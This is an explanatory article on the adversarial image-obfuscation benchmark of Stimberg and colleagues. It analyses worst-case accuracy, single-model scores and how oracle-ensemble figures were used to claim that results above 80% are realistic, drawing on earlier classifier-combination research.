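# Ensemble oracles as estimates of the best attainable worst-case accuracy

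## The obfuscation benchmark and its worst-case score

An oracle ensemble is a hypothetical combination of trained machine-learning models that counts as right whenever at least one of the models is right. Nobody could deploy one, because picking the right model requires knowing the true answer. Researchers use its score to estimate how well a real system might do on a test where every existing model falls short. The combined models are called the pool, and each model is a member.

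In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) estimated the best attainable worst-case accuracy on a test of deliberately disguised images. Their best single model scored about 62%, and they concluded from oracle scores that results above 80% were realistic. Both numbers depend heavily on the test images and on an unusually strict scoring rule.

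### Classifiers, robustness and moderation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is its answer. Developers train classifiers on large collections of labelled photographs. The standard collection for research is ImageNet, whose usual version sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, including more than 100 breeds of dog.

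A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare models from different teams. A robustness benchmark alters pictures that classifiers already handle well and measures how much accuracy remains. The widely used ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, frost and noise, at five levels of severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses those images, leaves out the highest level because the damage often hides the object completely. The same concern applies to any test that damages its images, because past some point a wrong answer no longer shows a weakness in the classifier.

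Content moderation gives a practical reason to test classifiers on heavily altered images. Online platforms use classifiers to catch images that break their rules, and people who want to get such images through alter them until the classifier misses them. These alterations can be obvious, as long as viewers can still tell what the picture shows. Most research on adversarial robustness, which studies inputs changed on purpose to fool a model, deals instead with changes too small for a person to notice. Stimberg and colleagues, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, say that their alterations resemble ones they had seen attackers use against Google's image policy classifiers.

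These alterations, called obfuscations, are strong, visible changes that should leave the content recognisable to people. Much of the argument about attainable scores depends on whether a particular change does so in a particular image, which is an empirical question.

### What the benchmark contains

The benchmark has 22 obfuscations, which fall into five loose groups: colour changes, geometric transformations, compositions that place the picture inside another one, overlays, and changes made by a machine-learning model. Ordinary ImageNet photographs of dogs, cars and clocks stand in for forbidden material. The finished images were released without the code that makes them. Here, "source image" means the original photograph, and "copy" means an altered version of it.

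Developers may train on 19 of the obfuscations. The other three are held out, which means that no model may train on them and that the main score comes from them alone. In general terms, they are:

- ColorPatternOverlay, which removes the picture's colours and lays a coloured pattern over it;
- LowContrastTriangles, which weakens the contrast by different amounts in different regions;
- PerspectiveComposition, which shows the picture at an angle inside another photograph, for instance as the display of a phone.

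A ResNet50, a common mid-sized classifier, scored above 80% on each of the 19 training obfuscations after training on all of them, but only 36.1%, 22.1% and 34.7% on the three held-out ones. A filter that handles known obfuscations can still be close to useless against new ones, so the benchmark holds some back to measure how well a classifier copes with obfuscations it hasn't seen.

Stimberg and colleagues chose the three held-out obfuscations partly because they cover several groups and recombine ideas from the training obfuscations, and partly because they are among the most difficult for several kinds of model. When the team scored its pretrained models on all 1,540 possible sets of three from the 22 obfuscations, the held-out set gave some of the lowest scores for nearly every model. The exception was the CLIP family, which performs unusually well on PerspectiveComposition. The 62% is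 therefore a score on a difficult set, and the same model would score higher on most other sets of three.

The benchmark asks for one of 16 broad classes, such as dog, bird, boat, bottle or clock, because the obfuscations are strong enough that asking even a person for a dog's exact breed would be unfair. Together, the 16 classes cover 207 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test images come from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs of each ImageNet class. This gives 10,350 source images and three held-out copies of each.

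### From probabilities to a score

For each copy, a model assigns probabilities to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each broad class, the scoring program averages the probabilities of the ImageNet classes that belong to it. The broad class with the highest average is the model's answer. Ordinary ImageNet models can therefore be tested without being retrained on the 16 classes.

Averaging the probabilities within each broad class, instead of summing them, can produce odd predictions. Suppose a model puts 98% of its probability on dog breeds and 1% on "airliner", the only member of the airplane class. The dog class has 109 members, so its average is 0.98/109, or about 0.9%, and the prediction is airplane. Averaging is the right rule if all 16 broad classes are equally common, which is how the final score weights them. But some misses may come from the conversion to 16 classes and have little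 to do with what the model can recognise.

In the second step, a model gets credit for a source image only if it answers correctly on all three held-out copies. This rule is meant to imitate an attacker who tries several obfuscations and needs only one to succeed. The imitation is limited because the copies are fixed in advance and not adapted to the model under test.

Finally, the benchmark computes accuracy within each of the 16 broad classes and averages the results. Dogs make up 109 of the 207 ImageNet classes, and the same share of the source images. Under a plain average over images, a classifier that recognised only dogs would therefore score almost 53%, and one that recognised only dogs and birds would score over 76%. Under the benchmark's average, the classifier that recognises only dogs scores 1/16, or 6.25%.

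But equal weighting gives small classes a large influence on the score. Airplane, cleaver and rotisserie contain one ImageNet class each, so 150 photographs account for 3/16 of the score. One photograph of an airplane counts as much as 109 photographs of dogs. If a model had a true accuracy of 62% in every class, the random selection of test photographs would still give its score a standard error of about one percentage point. That is small compared with the gaps at issue here, but it makes differences of about a point between models hard to interpret. A few ruined copies in a small class can also noticeably lower the best attainable score.

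The worst-case accuracy is the share of source images that a model classifies correctly in all three held-out copies, with each broad class weighted equally.

### Why the score is harsh

With 100 source images, a model that is 85% accurate on each of the three held-out obfuscations makes 15 errors on each set of copies. If all the errors fall on the same 15 source images, the model classifies every copy of the other 85 correctly, and its worst-case accuracy is 85%. If no source image has more than one error, the errors affect 45 source images and the worst-case accuracy is 55%. If errors on the three copies are independent, the expected worst-case accuracy is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%.

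In general, write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the accuracies on the three obfuscations and W for the worst-case accuracy. Then

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 2 ≤ W ≤ the smallest of a₁, a₂ and a₃,

and W also cannot fall below zero. These limits survive the equal weighting of classes, because they hold within each class and averaging preserves them. A worst-case score in the low sixties is therefore compatible with a model that answers most individual copies correctly, and it would be a mistake to read 62% as the share of disguised images that a model gets right.

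### What single models scored

Stimberg and colleagues tested models from five collections, none of them trained on the obfuscations, and the table gives the best model from each. Inception ResNet V2 and BiT (Big Transfer) are convolutional networks, which interpret an image by combining small local patterns. ConvNext is a more recent design of the same type. ViT-B8 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and relates them to one another. CLIP ViT L14 is also a vision transformer, but it learned from images paired with text and classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The "if independent" column gives the product of the three held-out accuracies.

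| Model | Unaltered images | ColorPattern-Overlay | LowContrast-Triangles | Perspective-Composition | If independent | Worst-case accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 22.6% | 38.4% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| BiT-M ResNet-152x4 | 97.8% | 64.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 15.8% | 22.7% |
| ConvNext-XLarge | 98.8% | 82.8% | 76.2% | 70.1% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
| ViT-B8 | 99.1% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 71.5% | 55.3% | 61.9% |
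| CLIP ViT L14 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 70.6% | 82.2% | 44.6% | 55.5% |

ViT-B8 has the highest worst-case score, 61.9%. It beats Inception ResNet V2 by more than 50 points on this score but by only about two points on unaltered images, so the benchmark separates models with similar ordinary accuracy. The paper calls ViT-B8 its largest vision transformer. ViT-L16 has more parameters, but ViT-B8 cuts the image into smaller squares and so processes it in finer detail. ViT-L16 scored 50.6%, and ViT-B32, the weakest vision transformer tested, scored 14.4%.

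All five models score roughly 3 to 11 points higher than they would if their errors were independent, because a model that misclassifies one copy of a source image is more likely to misclassify another. This is probably partly because certain broad classes are harder than others under every obfuscation, and it may also be partly because some photographs were difficult before anyone altered them. The figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

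ViT-B8 does not lead on every obfuscation, and on PerspectiveComposition it trails CLIP ViT L14 by 10.7 points. A model's worst-case accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy on its hardest obfuscation, so ViT-B8 could have scored at most 71.5%, even if its errors on the other obfuscations had all fallen on the same images. The paper suggests that a picture inside another photograph is a fairly natural sight, and that CLIP's training data may have included similar images. ConvNext-XLarge loses to ViT-B8 on all three held-out obfuscations but beats it on several of the training ones, including by 8.7 points on PhotoComposition, which pastes the picture onto another photograph. The paper's text reports 8 such wins across the 22 obfuscations, but its printed accuracies give 10. Either way, different designs fail on different images, which makes combining them tempting.

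The paper also gives two counts of its pretrained models, 33 in the abstract and 38 in the body. The appendix lists 33 models from four collections plus five CLIP models, so the abstract probably leaves out the CLIP models. The difference matters a little because the largest pool in the paper's oracle calculation contains all 38.

These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and a limited search found no later result on the held-out worst-case score. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) reused the obfuscated images as one of 23 datasets for testing a method that estimates a classifier's accuracy without labels. It reports that the method's estimate for a ResNet-50 was off by 4.58 points on these images, but this is not a new worst-case score. *LAION-C* (2025) tests newer models on a different set of strong artificial distortions, so its scores do not carry over. Image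 models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a current one may well do better than 61.9%, though this is a guess.

### The missing 38 points

ViT-B8 falls 38.1 points short of a perfect 100%. Some of that loss must come from copies that a person would easily recognise but the model got wrong, and a better model could recover those points. Some of it may come from copies in which the obfuscation wiped out the object, or from photographs whose ImageNet label was wrong. Under the strict scoring rule, a system that depends on recognising the object can't get credit for a source image if even one of its three copies is unrecognisable, however clear the other two are.

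The benchmark's ceiling is the highest worst-case score that any system could reach. It is at least 61.9%, which ViT-B8, the best model of 2023, achieved, but the scores of single models don't show how much of the remaining 38 points any system could recover. If the ceiling were 65%, ViT-B8 would already be close to it and further work on this benchmark would be mostly wasted, whereas a ceiling of 95% would mean that most of the model's failures were avoidable.

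## How the oracle ceiling is calculated, and the published figures

Stimberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling by pooling the models they had tested and calculating what the pool would score if someone always picked the right model. A source image counts only when all three of its copies get a correct answer, so different rules for picking models can give very different scores from the same answers.

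### Four scores from one table

Every version starts from a table of right and wrong answers. Let c(m, o, i) be 1 if member m gives the correct broad class for copy o of source image i, and 0 otherwise. With three held-out copies of each of 10,350 source images, each member fills 31,050 cells, and a pool of 38 members fills about 1.18 million. Once the models have classified the test images, calculating oracle scores is just arithmetic and takes very little compute. The table omits, among other things, how confident a model was and which wrong class it chose.

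Every cell is 0 or 1, so the minimum over a set of answers is 1 when all of them are right, and the maximum is 1 when at least one is. "Average over i" below means the benchmark's class-weighted average.

A single model m gets its ordinary worst-case accuracy:

average over i of [ min over o of c(m, o, i) ]

The simplest way to combine models is per-obfuscation choice, which uses one fixed member for each obfuscation. Let b(o) be the member with the highest accuracy on obfuscation o. The score is:

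average over i of [ min over o of c(b(o), o, i) ]

The other two scores are oracles, which means that the true label decides whose answer counts. The one-member oracle credits a source image if some single member is right on all three copies:

average over i of [ max over m of ( min over o of c(m, o, i) ) ]

The per-copy oracle credits a source image if each copy has at least one member that is right on it, and those can be three different members:

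average over i of [ min over o of ( max over m of c(m, o, i) ) ]

The two oracle formulas differ only in whether the maximum or the minimum is taken first. The order matters under the strict three-copy rule, but on an ordinary benchmark, with one version of each image, the minimum has no effect and the two oracles give the same number.

The one-member oracle can never score higher than the per-copy oracle. If a source image counts as correct under the one-member oracle, some member is right on all three of its copies. Each copy then has at least one member that is right, so the image also counts as correct under the per-copy oracle. Because this holds for every source image, the ordering also holds for any weighted average over images, including the benchmark's. This is a special case of the max–min inequality. The two scores are equal only if, whenever each of a source image's three copies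 has a member that is right, a single member is right on all three.

By the same reasoning, the one-member oracle scores at least as high as the best single model, and the per-copy oracle scores at least as high as per-obfuscation choice. Adding a member to the pool can lower a majority vote's score, but it can't lower either oracle score, however bad the new member is, because its wrong answers never count against the pool.

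Per-obfuscation choice can score above or below the single models. Suppose there are ten images, each with three obfuscated copies. A is right on every copy of images 1 to 6 and wrong on everything else, while B is right only on the third copy of images 4 to 10. B is more accurate on the third obfuscation, with 70% against 60%, so per-obfuscation choice uses A for the first two copies and B for the third. The combination is right on all three copies only for images 4, 5 and 6, because B misses images 1 to 3 and A misses images 7 to 10. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore 30%, compared with 60% for A alone.

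### Eight source images

A small example shows how far apart the scores can be. A pool has two members, A and B, and the test has eight source images with three copies each.

| Source image | Copies A gets right | Copies B gets right | Per-obfuscation choice (A, A, B) | One-member oracle | Per-copy oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | credit | credit | credit |
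| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | credit | – | credit |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | credit | – | credit |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 3 | credit | – | credit |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 1 | – | – | credit |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | none | – | credit | credit |
| 7 | none | 1, 2, 3 | – | credit | credit |
| 8 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | – | – | – |
| Score | 25% alone | 25% alone | 50% | 37.5% | 87.5% |

Each model alone gets every copy right for two of the eight source images. A is more accurate on copies 1 and 2 (75% and 87.5%, against 50% and 37.5% for B), and B is more accurate on copy 3 (62.5% against 37.5%). Per-obfuscation choice therefore uses A for copies 1 and 2 and B for copy 3. This works for image 1 and for images 2, 3 and 4, where A gets the first two copies right and B gets the third. It fails on image 5, where B is needed for copy 1, and on images 6 and 7, where one model alone would have got every copy right but the combination does not.

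Compared with per-obfuscation choice, the one-member oracle gains images 6 and 7 but loses images 2, 3 and 4, so its accuracy is lower, at 37.5%. The per-copy oracle accepts any mixture of models and gets every image right except image 8, because neither model classifies its third copy correctly. In this example, "the share of images that the pool can handle" is 37.5% or 87.5%, depending on the oracle.

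In the example, exactly one of the two models is right on 18 of the 24 copies, and the per-copy oracle uses the true label to pick that model every time. If a coin flip decided between A and B on each copy instead, image 1 would always succeed, image 8 would always fail, and each of the other six would succeed with probability 1/8. The expected score would be (1 + 6/8)/8, or about 22%, which is lower than using either model alone. The models' answers are the same in both cases, so the gap between 22% and the oracle's 87.5% comes entirely from using the true label to choose between them.

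### The published figures

Stimberg and colleagues describe their oracle calculation in a short appendix on the benchmark's "upper ceiling". They did it because they expected some images to be unrecognizable despite careful tuning of the obfuscations. They add that this is not unusual, since even unaltered ImageNet contains wrong labels and photographs that people fail to label correctly.

The first oracle used one of two models for each obfuscation, with ViT-B8 for ColorPatternOverlay and LowContrastTriangles and CLIP ViT L14 for PerspectiveComposition. Its worst-case accuracy was 69.82%, almost 8 points above ViT-B8 alone. The second combined the same two models "on an image-by-image basis", counting an answer as correct if either model was right, and reached 80.36%. Using the same image-by-image method with the best model from each of the five families gave 86.89%, and using it with all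 38 pretrained models gave 95.12%.

| Pool | How the answers combine | Worst-case accuracy | Still missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B8 | one model | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| ViT-B8 and CLIP ViT L14 | per-obfuscation choice | 69.82% | 30.18% |
| ViT-B8 and CLIP ViT L14 | either model right | 80.36% | 19.64% |
| Best model of each of five families | any model right | 86.89% | 13.11% |
| All 38 pretrained models | any model right | 95.12% | 4.88% |

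Stimberg and colleagues say the last figure might be too extreme, because adding enough random models would bring the score arbitrarily close to 100%. They still conclude that results over 80%, which they describe as roughly 20% higher than their best models, are realistic. They don't say which row the 80% comes from, but the obvious candidate is 80.36%, 18.5 points above ViT-B8.

Adding CLIP ViT L14 to ViT-B8, with an oracle to choose between them, recovers 18.5 of the 38.1 points that ViT-B8 loses, or almost half. CLIP complements ViT-B8 well because it is strongest on the obfuscation where ViT-B8 is weakest. The other three family-best models together add only 6.5 more points.

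The 95.12% in the last row warrants more suspicion than the other figures because it is the most exposed to inflation by luck. Of the 38 models, 16 have worst-case accuracies below 10% on their own, including all ten Inception and ResNet models. Nobody would choose these models for a moderation system, but adding them to an oracle ensemble can never lower its score. The oracle rules give a weak model's lucky correct answer the same credit as a strong model's confident one. How much luck inflates the scores depends on the size and variety of the pool.

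All four results appear to weight classes equally, as the benchmark does, because the gap of "almost 8%" between 69.82% and ViT-B8 matches only ViT-B8's weighted score of 61.9%. When Stimberg and colleagues rescored the models without this weighting, CLIP ViT L14, a member of the pool, fell from 55.5% to 28.8%, most likely because it does badly on one of the biggest classes. An unweighted version of the oracle table could look quite different, but the appendix doesn't contain one.

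The second decimal place also implies too much precision. The score of 80.36% is exact for these test photographs, but as with the single models, the choice of photographs gives it a standard error of nearly one point, so the score on new photographs of the same kind could be slightly under 80%. The five-family figure of 86.89% is well above 80%, but it relies on three more models.

### Which oracle produced 80.36%?

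The appendix has no formula, and its description of the calculation fits two different oracles. Stimberg and colleagues credit the pool whenever at least one of its models predicts the right broad class. They describe this as "image-by-image", but the paper uses "image" for both source images and copies. If the phrase means copy by copy, this is the per-copy oracle. If it means source image by source image, and a model must predict the right class for all three copies to get credit, this is the one-member oracle.

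The wording best fits the per-copy oracle. A model makes a prediction for one copy at a time, so a rule about correct predictions most naturally applies to each copy, with the worst-case rule applied afterwards, as for any model. The order of the appendix also supports this reading, because Stimberg and colleagues introduce the 80.36% as going further than per-obfuscation choice. The per-copy oracle always scores at least as high as per-obfuscation choice, but the one-member oracle can score lower, as in the eight-image example.

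The published scores don't show which reading is correct, because the figure of 80.36% for ViT-B8 and CLIP ViT L14 is possible under both. Under the one-member reading, the result could be anywhere from 61.9%, if CLIP succeeded only where ViT-B8 already did, to 100%. Under the per-copy reading, the range is 69.82% to 100%.

They do give a weak hint, though. If 80.36% is a one-member score, then both models get full marks on 61.9 + 55.5 − 80.36, or 37.0%, of source images. If their successes were independent, they would overlap on 0.619 × 0.555, or 34.4%. An overlap so close to chance would be odd, because both models face the same damaged copies and one would expect the hard ones to be hard for both.

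The per-copy reading implies that the two models share more errors than chance would produce, as image classifiers usually do. If they erred independently on each obfuscation, both would be wrong on 3.1% of ColorPatternOverlay copies, 3.1% of LowContrastTriangles copies and 5.1% of PerspectiveComposition copies. Even if none of those failures fell on the same source image, the per-copy score would be about 88.7%, eight points above the published score. The shared errors are only circumstantial evidence for the per-copy reading, because CLIP's unusual weakness on particular classes could also pull its overlap with ViT-B8 down towards the chance level.

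Stimberg and colleagues released code for evaluating models on the benchmark. If the release includes the script behind the oracle scores, that script would show whether the per-copy reading is correct. The per-copy reading is based only on the wording and the arithmetic, without a check of the code.

The argument about the ceiling holds under either reading. If 80.36% is a per-copy score, then for about four fifths of source images, ViT-B8 or CLIP classifies each copy correctly, but the model that is right may change from copy to copy. The share of source images for which one model alone classifies every copy correctly is between 61.9% and 80.36%. A system built from these two models would have to choose the right one for each copy, sometimes switching between copies of the same photograph.

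If the figure is instead a one-member score, then for each of those source images, either ViT-B8 or CLIP is right on all three copies. That would be a stronger result, because one model is less likely to get all three copies right by luck than two models are between them, and because a system would need to choose the right model only once per source image. The per-copy score for the same pair would be at least 80.36% and probably higher. Reading the figure as a per-copy score is therefore also the more cautious choice, because if that reading is wrong, the evidence for a high ceiling is stronger.

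### Why 69.82% is a different kind of number

The published score of 69.82% differs in kind from the others because of how it uses the true labels. It comes from per-obfuscation choice, which uses the labels to pick a model for each obfuscation, making three decisions for the whole test set. The chosen model then handles every copy with that obfuscation, whatever the picture shows. The image-by-image oracle can use the true label on each of the 31,050 copies.

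So a real system could come close to 69.82% without access to any labels if it could identify the obfuscation. It would only have to recognise PerspectiveComposition and send those copies to CLIP. ViT-B8 handles both ColorPatternOverlay and LowContrastTriangles, so confusing those two wouldn't lower the system's accuracy.

Sorting the images by type looks easy. Stimberg and colleagues built PerspectiveComposition from just 14 background photographs, each with a fixed place for the inserted picture, while ColorPatternOverlay uses nine patterns in nine colours. The two look so different that someone who has seen a few examples of each would rarely confuse them. Nobody seems to have published a test of a program that does this sorting on the benchmark, so the expectation that it would work well is based only on the descriptions.

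If the system sends a share e of the copies of each obfuscation to the wrong model, worst-case accuracy falls by at most 3e, because each misdirected copy can cause at most one source image to be counted as wrong. With 1% of copies misdirected, worst-case accuracy would still be at least 66.8%. The actual loss would be smaller, since the wrong model often gives the right answer.

This makes 69.82% much better evidence than 80.36% about what a system can do. It nearly describes a system that someone could build from two existing models and a simple sorter, and it raises the firm lower limit on the ceiling from 61.9% to nearly 70%. A source image counts towards 80.36% as long as the right answer appeared somewhere in the pool. When ViT-B8 answers "bear" and CLIP answers "dog", the oracle takes whichever matches the label, even though the copy itself may contain no usable sign of which model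 is right.

Even if such a combination could be built, the benchmark's rules would not allow its models to be chosen this way. Stimberg and colleagues knew to use CLIP for PerspectiveComposition because they had the held-out scores. A developer following the rules would have to choose using the training obfuscations. The closest ones are PerspectiveTransform and PhotoComposition, which PerspectiveComposition combines. Among the five family-best models, ConvNext-XLarge leads on both, with 91.3% and 91.8%, against 85.7% and 86.1% for CLIP. A developer would therefore sensibly choose ConvNext-XLarge, but it gets only 70.1% on PerspectiveComposition, slightly less than ViT-B8. The combination could not have scored above 70.1%, and it might have done worse than ViT-B8 alone.

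Stimberg and colleagues say they picked the models with the best results on each held-out obfuscation, but they used ViT-B8 for ColorPatternOverlay, where it scored 86.6% against 87.1% for ViT-L16 in their detailed results. The half-point difference is well within sampling error. Switching to ViT-L16 could have moved the 69.82% in either direction, because the result of choosing a model for each obfuscation depends on which images each model gets right as well as how many.

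### From 80.36% to a realistic target

Stimberg and colleagues go from the oracle scores to their conclusion in a single sentence, and they don't spell out the reasoning in between. An oracle score is a fact about a table of right and wrong answers. Turning it into a statement about what a future system could achieve takes several further assumptions, and the argument is easier to judge with them written out:

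1. If some model answers an image correctly, the image still shows its class.
2. If each such image shows its class, one system could answer them all.
3. What one system could answer is a realistic target.
4. Images that no model answers are beyond recognition.

In these premises, "image" means a single copy. A source image counts toward the 80.36% only if, for each of its three copies, at least one of the two models answers correctly.

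The first premise is that a model's correct answer shows that the object is still visible in the picture in some sense. If CLIP correctly labels a heavily disguised photograph of a boat, then by this premise the obfuscation has not destroyed the image of the boat. The premise fails whenever a model gets the right answer for some reason other than what the picture shows.

The second premise is that a single system could succeed on every picture where the oracle does, even though the oracle's successes come from two models that differ in design and training. The system would have to combine these successes without losing some to gain others. It would also have to do this without the label, which the oracle had throughout.

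The third premise concerns effort. A system can be possible in principle but out of reach for any developer who has ordinary data and computing power and follows the rule against training on the held-out obfuscations. Stimberg and colleagues use the word "realistic", which is a stronger term than "possible".

With these three premises in place, 80.36% supports the conclusion that results over 80% are realistic. That conclusion doesn't need the fourth premise, because a target can be reasonable even if much higher scores are possible, but calling the oracle score a ceiling does. Let S be the source images that the pool covers and R the source images in which all three copies still show their class. Under the first premise, every image in S is also in R, so the share of source images that are recognisable throughout is at least as large as the oracle score. If the fourth premise also holds,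 every image in R is also in S, so that share is no larger than the oracle score and the two are equal.

The published figures show that the first and fourth premises can't both hold for every pool. The five-model pool covers 6.5% of source images that ViT-B8 and CLIP ViT L14 don't cover between them. The fourth premise, applied to the two-model pool, implies that each of these source images has at least one copy that is beyond recognition, but the first premise, applied to the five-model pool, implies that all of their copies still show their class.

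Stimberg and colleagues' treatment of the 95.12% raises the same difficulty. If every correct answer were a sign that the class is visible, the largest pool would give the best estimate of the ceiling, and they would have no reason to call it extreme. Their worry about random models implies that the first premise fails for a large enough pool. They don't say at what size the failures begin, or why a pool of two should be free of them.

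## What an oracle score is an upper bound on

Stimberg and colleagues present their oracle scores as estimates of an "upper ceiling" for the benchmark. The oracle is much older than the benchmark, and it was originally used as an upper limit only on what a rule can score by choosing among the answers of a fixed set of trained classifiers.

### A yardstick for combining classifiers

Researchers combine classifiers in two broad ways, fusion and selection. Fusion merges the members' answers, for instance by majority vote. Selection uses only the answer of the member most competent to handle the input. Kuncheva and Rodríguez point out that selection presupposes an oracle that can identify this member. In practice, a selector relies on estimates of competence, such as how well each member did on similar inputs. To find out how accurate perfect selection would be, researchers use the true labels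 to choose the member.

Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin (2001), in *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion*, reported oracle scores next to the accuracies of many real combination methods. One of their data sets, Satimage, consists of satellite pixels showing six kinds of ground. The other, Phoneme, contains nasal and oral speech sounds. Each member saw only two of the available measurements. With 2,000 training examples, the test results were:

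| Data set | Classes | Members | Best member | Best combination | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satimage | 6 | 6 | 80.6% | 84.6% | 90.5% |
| Phoneme | 2 | 10 | 75.2% | 78.0% | 97.6% |

Kuncheva and colleagues wrote that the gap between the best member and the oracle "presumably" shows the potential of the pool. But in their results, the gap was more than twice as large on Phoneme as on Satimage, while combining the members gained only 2.8 points on Phoneme and almost 4 on Satimage. They suspected that dependencies between the classifiers were the cause.

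In *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, Shipp and Kuncheva (2002) described the oracle as an abstraction that serves only as a "possible upper limit". They left it out of their main comparison because it is "not a true combination method". They built 14,700 teams of three classifiers on breast cancer data. Across those teams, the accuracies of the real combination methods rose and fell together, but the oracle score followed a different pattern, so a high oracle score did not reliably indicate a team that combined well.

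Later work on selection kept the oracle as a reference point. *META-DES.Oracle* (2018) calls it the ideal selection scheme and uses it to judge how much a selector could still improve. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) defines it in much the same way. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) gives a striking example with a pool of five perceptrons, simple classifiers that each separate two classes with a straight line. The best of them was right 53.5% of the time and the others about 50%, yet the oracle score was 99.5%. The paper treats this gap as a challenge for the selector, which has to choose the right perceptron for each input.

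### The limit on selectors

The oracle score really is an upper limit for selectors, and the proof is short. Take any selector, and let s(o, i) be the member whose answer it uses for copy o of source image i. The selector is right on that copy only if this member is right, in which case at least one member of the pool is right. So

c(s(o, i), o, i) ≤ max over m of c(m, o, i).

The inequality holds for each of the three copies, so it still holds when we take the minimum over copies on both sides and then average over source images with any weights. The left side is then the selector's worst-case accuracy, and the right side is the per-copy oracle score.

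The proof holds however the selector chooses. The selector may use the pixels, the members' confidence or the other two copies, and it may be a large neural network trained for the task. The proof also covers majority votes, because at least one member must have predicted the winning class. If 80.36% is a per-copy score, no selector or vote that chooses only from the answers of ViT-B8 and CLIP ViT L14 can score higher on these test images. On a new set of photographs, the limit would be that set's oracle score.

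The one-member oracle gives a weaker guarantee because its score is an upper bound only for selectors that use the same member for all three copies of a source image. A selector that uses different members for different copies can score higher, as per-obfuscation choice did in the eight-image example.

### Systems that can beat the oracle

The proof requires the system to give one of its members' answers. Averaging the members' probabilities breaks that condition, and Kuncheva and colleagues describe averaging as the favourite among the simple combination rules. Suppose two models assign these probabilities to a picture:

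| | Dog | Cat | Bear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.275 |

A answers dog and B answers bear. If the picture shows a cat, both are wrong and the oracle gets no credit. The average ranks cat first and is right, because A gives almost no probability to bear and B gives almost none to dog, so cat is the only class with a substantial probability from both. On a test made up only of such pictures, the oracle would score 0% and the average 100%.

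The example also counts against the fourth premise, that an image cannot be recognized if no model gets it right. Both models get this image wrong, but their probabilities contain enough information to get it right. The oracle calculation discards that information when it reduces each prediction to right or wrong.

A trained combination rule can do the same thing. Kuncheva and colleagues tested a look-up table that stores, for every possible set of member predictions, the class that was most often correct in the training data. They illustrate it with invented counts for two classifiers, three classes and 100 examples. In nine of the examples, one classifier predicts class 1 and the other predicts class 2, but the correct class is 3 in six of them and 1 in the other three. The table therefore gives class 3 and gets six right, while the oracle gets three. Over all 100 examples, though, the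 oracle gets 71 right and the table gets 59.

The oracle usually beats averaging in practice too. Averaging can do better only on inputs that every member gets wrong, and it can do worse wherever the members disagree and one of them is right. On Satimage, averaging scored 83.9% and the oracle scored 90.5%. These results make it unlikely, though still possible, that averaging would beat the oracle on the obfuscation benchmark.

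With only two classes, averaging can't beat the oracle, because if every member gives the wrong class more than half of the probability, the average does too. Both of Shipp and Kuncheva's data sets had two classes. *A theoretical study on six classifier fusion strategies* (Kuncheva, 2002) also analysed a two-class setting, and derived error formulas for the oracle and five simple rules, including the average and the majority vote. *Special Session on Random Forest and Ensembles* (Termenón, 2012) summarises the numerical results and reports that the oracle did best. It could not have done worse than the other five, because none of them overrules a unanimous pool when there are two classes. The obfuscation benchmark has 16 classes, so that guarantee doesn't carry over to it.

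The oracle score doesn't limit the accuracy of a newly trained model, whatever the number of classes. Published accuracies show that a ceiling based on the wrong pool could be far too low. Suppose we pooled Inception ResNet V2 with the ResNet50 that Stimberg and colleagues trained on all 19 training obfuscations. These models correctly classify 22.6% and 22.1% of LowContrastTriangles copies. Even if they were never right on the same copy, they would cover only 44.7% of the copies, so the pool's oracle score for worst-case accuracy could be no higher. ViT-B8 scores 61.9%, at least 17 points above the pool's oracle score.

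### Upper bounds in adversarial testing

The literature on adversarial robustness uses "upper bound" in another sense. There, the bound is on the robustness of one given model, meaning the share of inputs on which no permitted alteration can fool it. Testers can't try every alteration, so they run an attack, which is a search for one that works. When the search fails, the input counts towards the model's accuracy, although a better search might have succeeded. The model's accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on its robustness, and a stronger attack lowers the estimate towards the true value.

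A stronger attack can only lower a model's score because it takes the minimum over more alterations, while a larger pool can only raise the oracle score because it takes the maximum over more models. Strengthening the attack makes an attack-based estimate more accurate, but enlarging the pool may not make the oracle estimate more accurate.

ViT-B8's 61.9% is an upper bound on its accuracy against an adversary. Adding a fourth held-out obfuscation, or searching for settings that are particularly hard for ViT-B8, could only lower it. Stimberg and colleagues did search for hard settings, but they used a BiT model, looking for the parameters that reduced its accuracy most and backing off when too many example images became unrecognisable. An attacker who targeted ViT-B8 would probably push its accuracy below 61.9%, but that has no bearing on how well another model could do on the existing copies.

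### Why the argument needs a lower bound

Stimberg and colleagues conclude that results above 80% are realistic, but an upper bound on selectors can't support that. The bound means that no selector can get more than 80.36% from the two models, but a real one might get 80%, 70%, or less than ViT-B8 alone.

The conclusion requires evidence that some system could answer at least about 80% of the source images, which would be a lower bound on the ceiling. The oracle score would be part of that evidence if every credited answer reflected real recognition, as the first premise implies. At least 80.36% of the source images would then be recognisable.

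The 95.12% from all 38 models is a valid upper bound on the accuracy of selectors that use those models, even if many of the credited answers were lucky. Luck only makes the bound less informative. But if 95.12% is read as a lower bound on the share of recognisable images, enough lucky answers would make it false by pushing it above the true share. Stimberg and colleagues' warning about random models therefore matters far more for the lower bound, which is easy to miss when the result is called an "upper ceiling".

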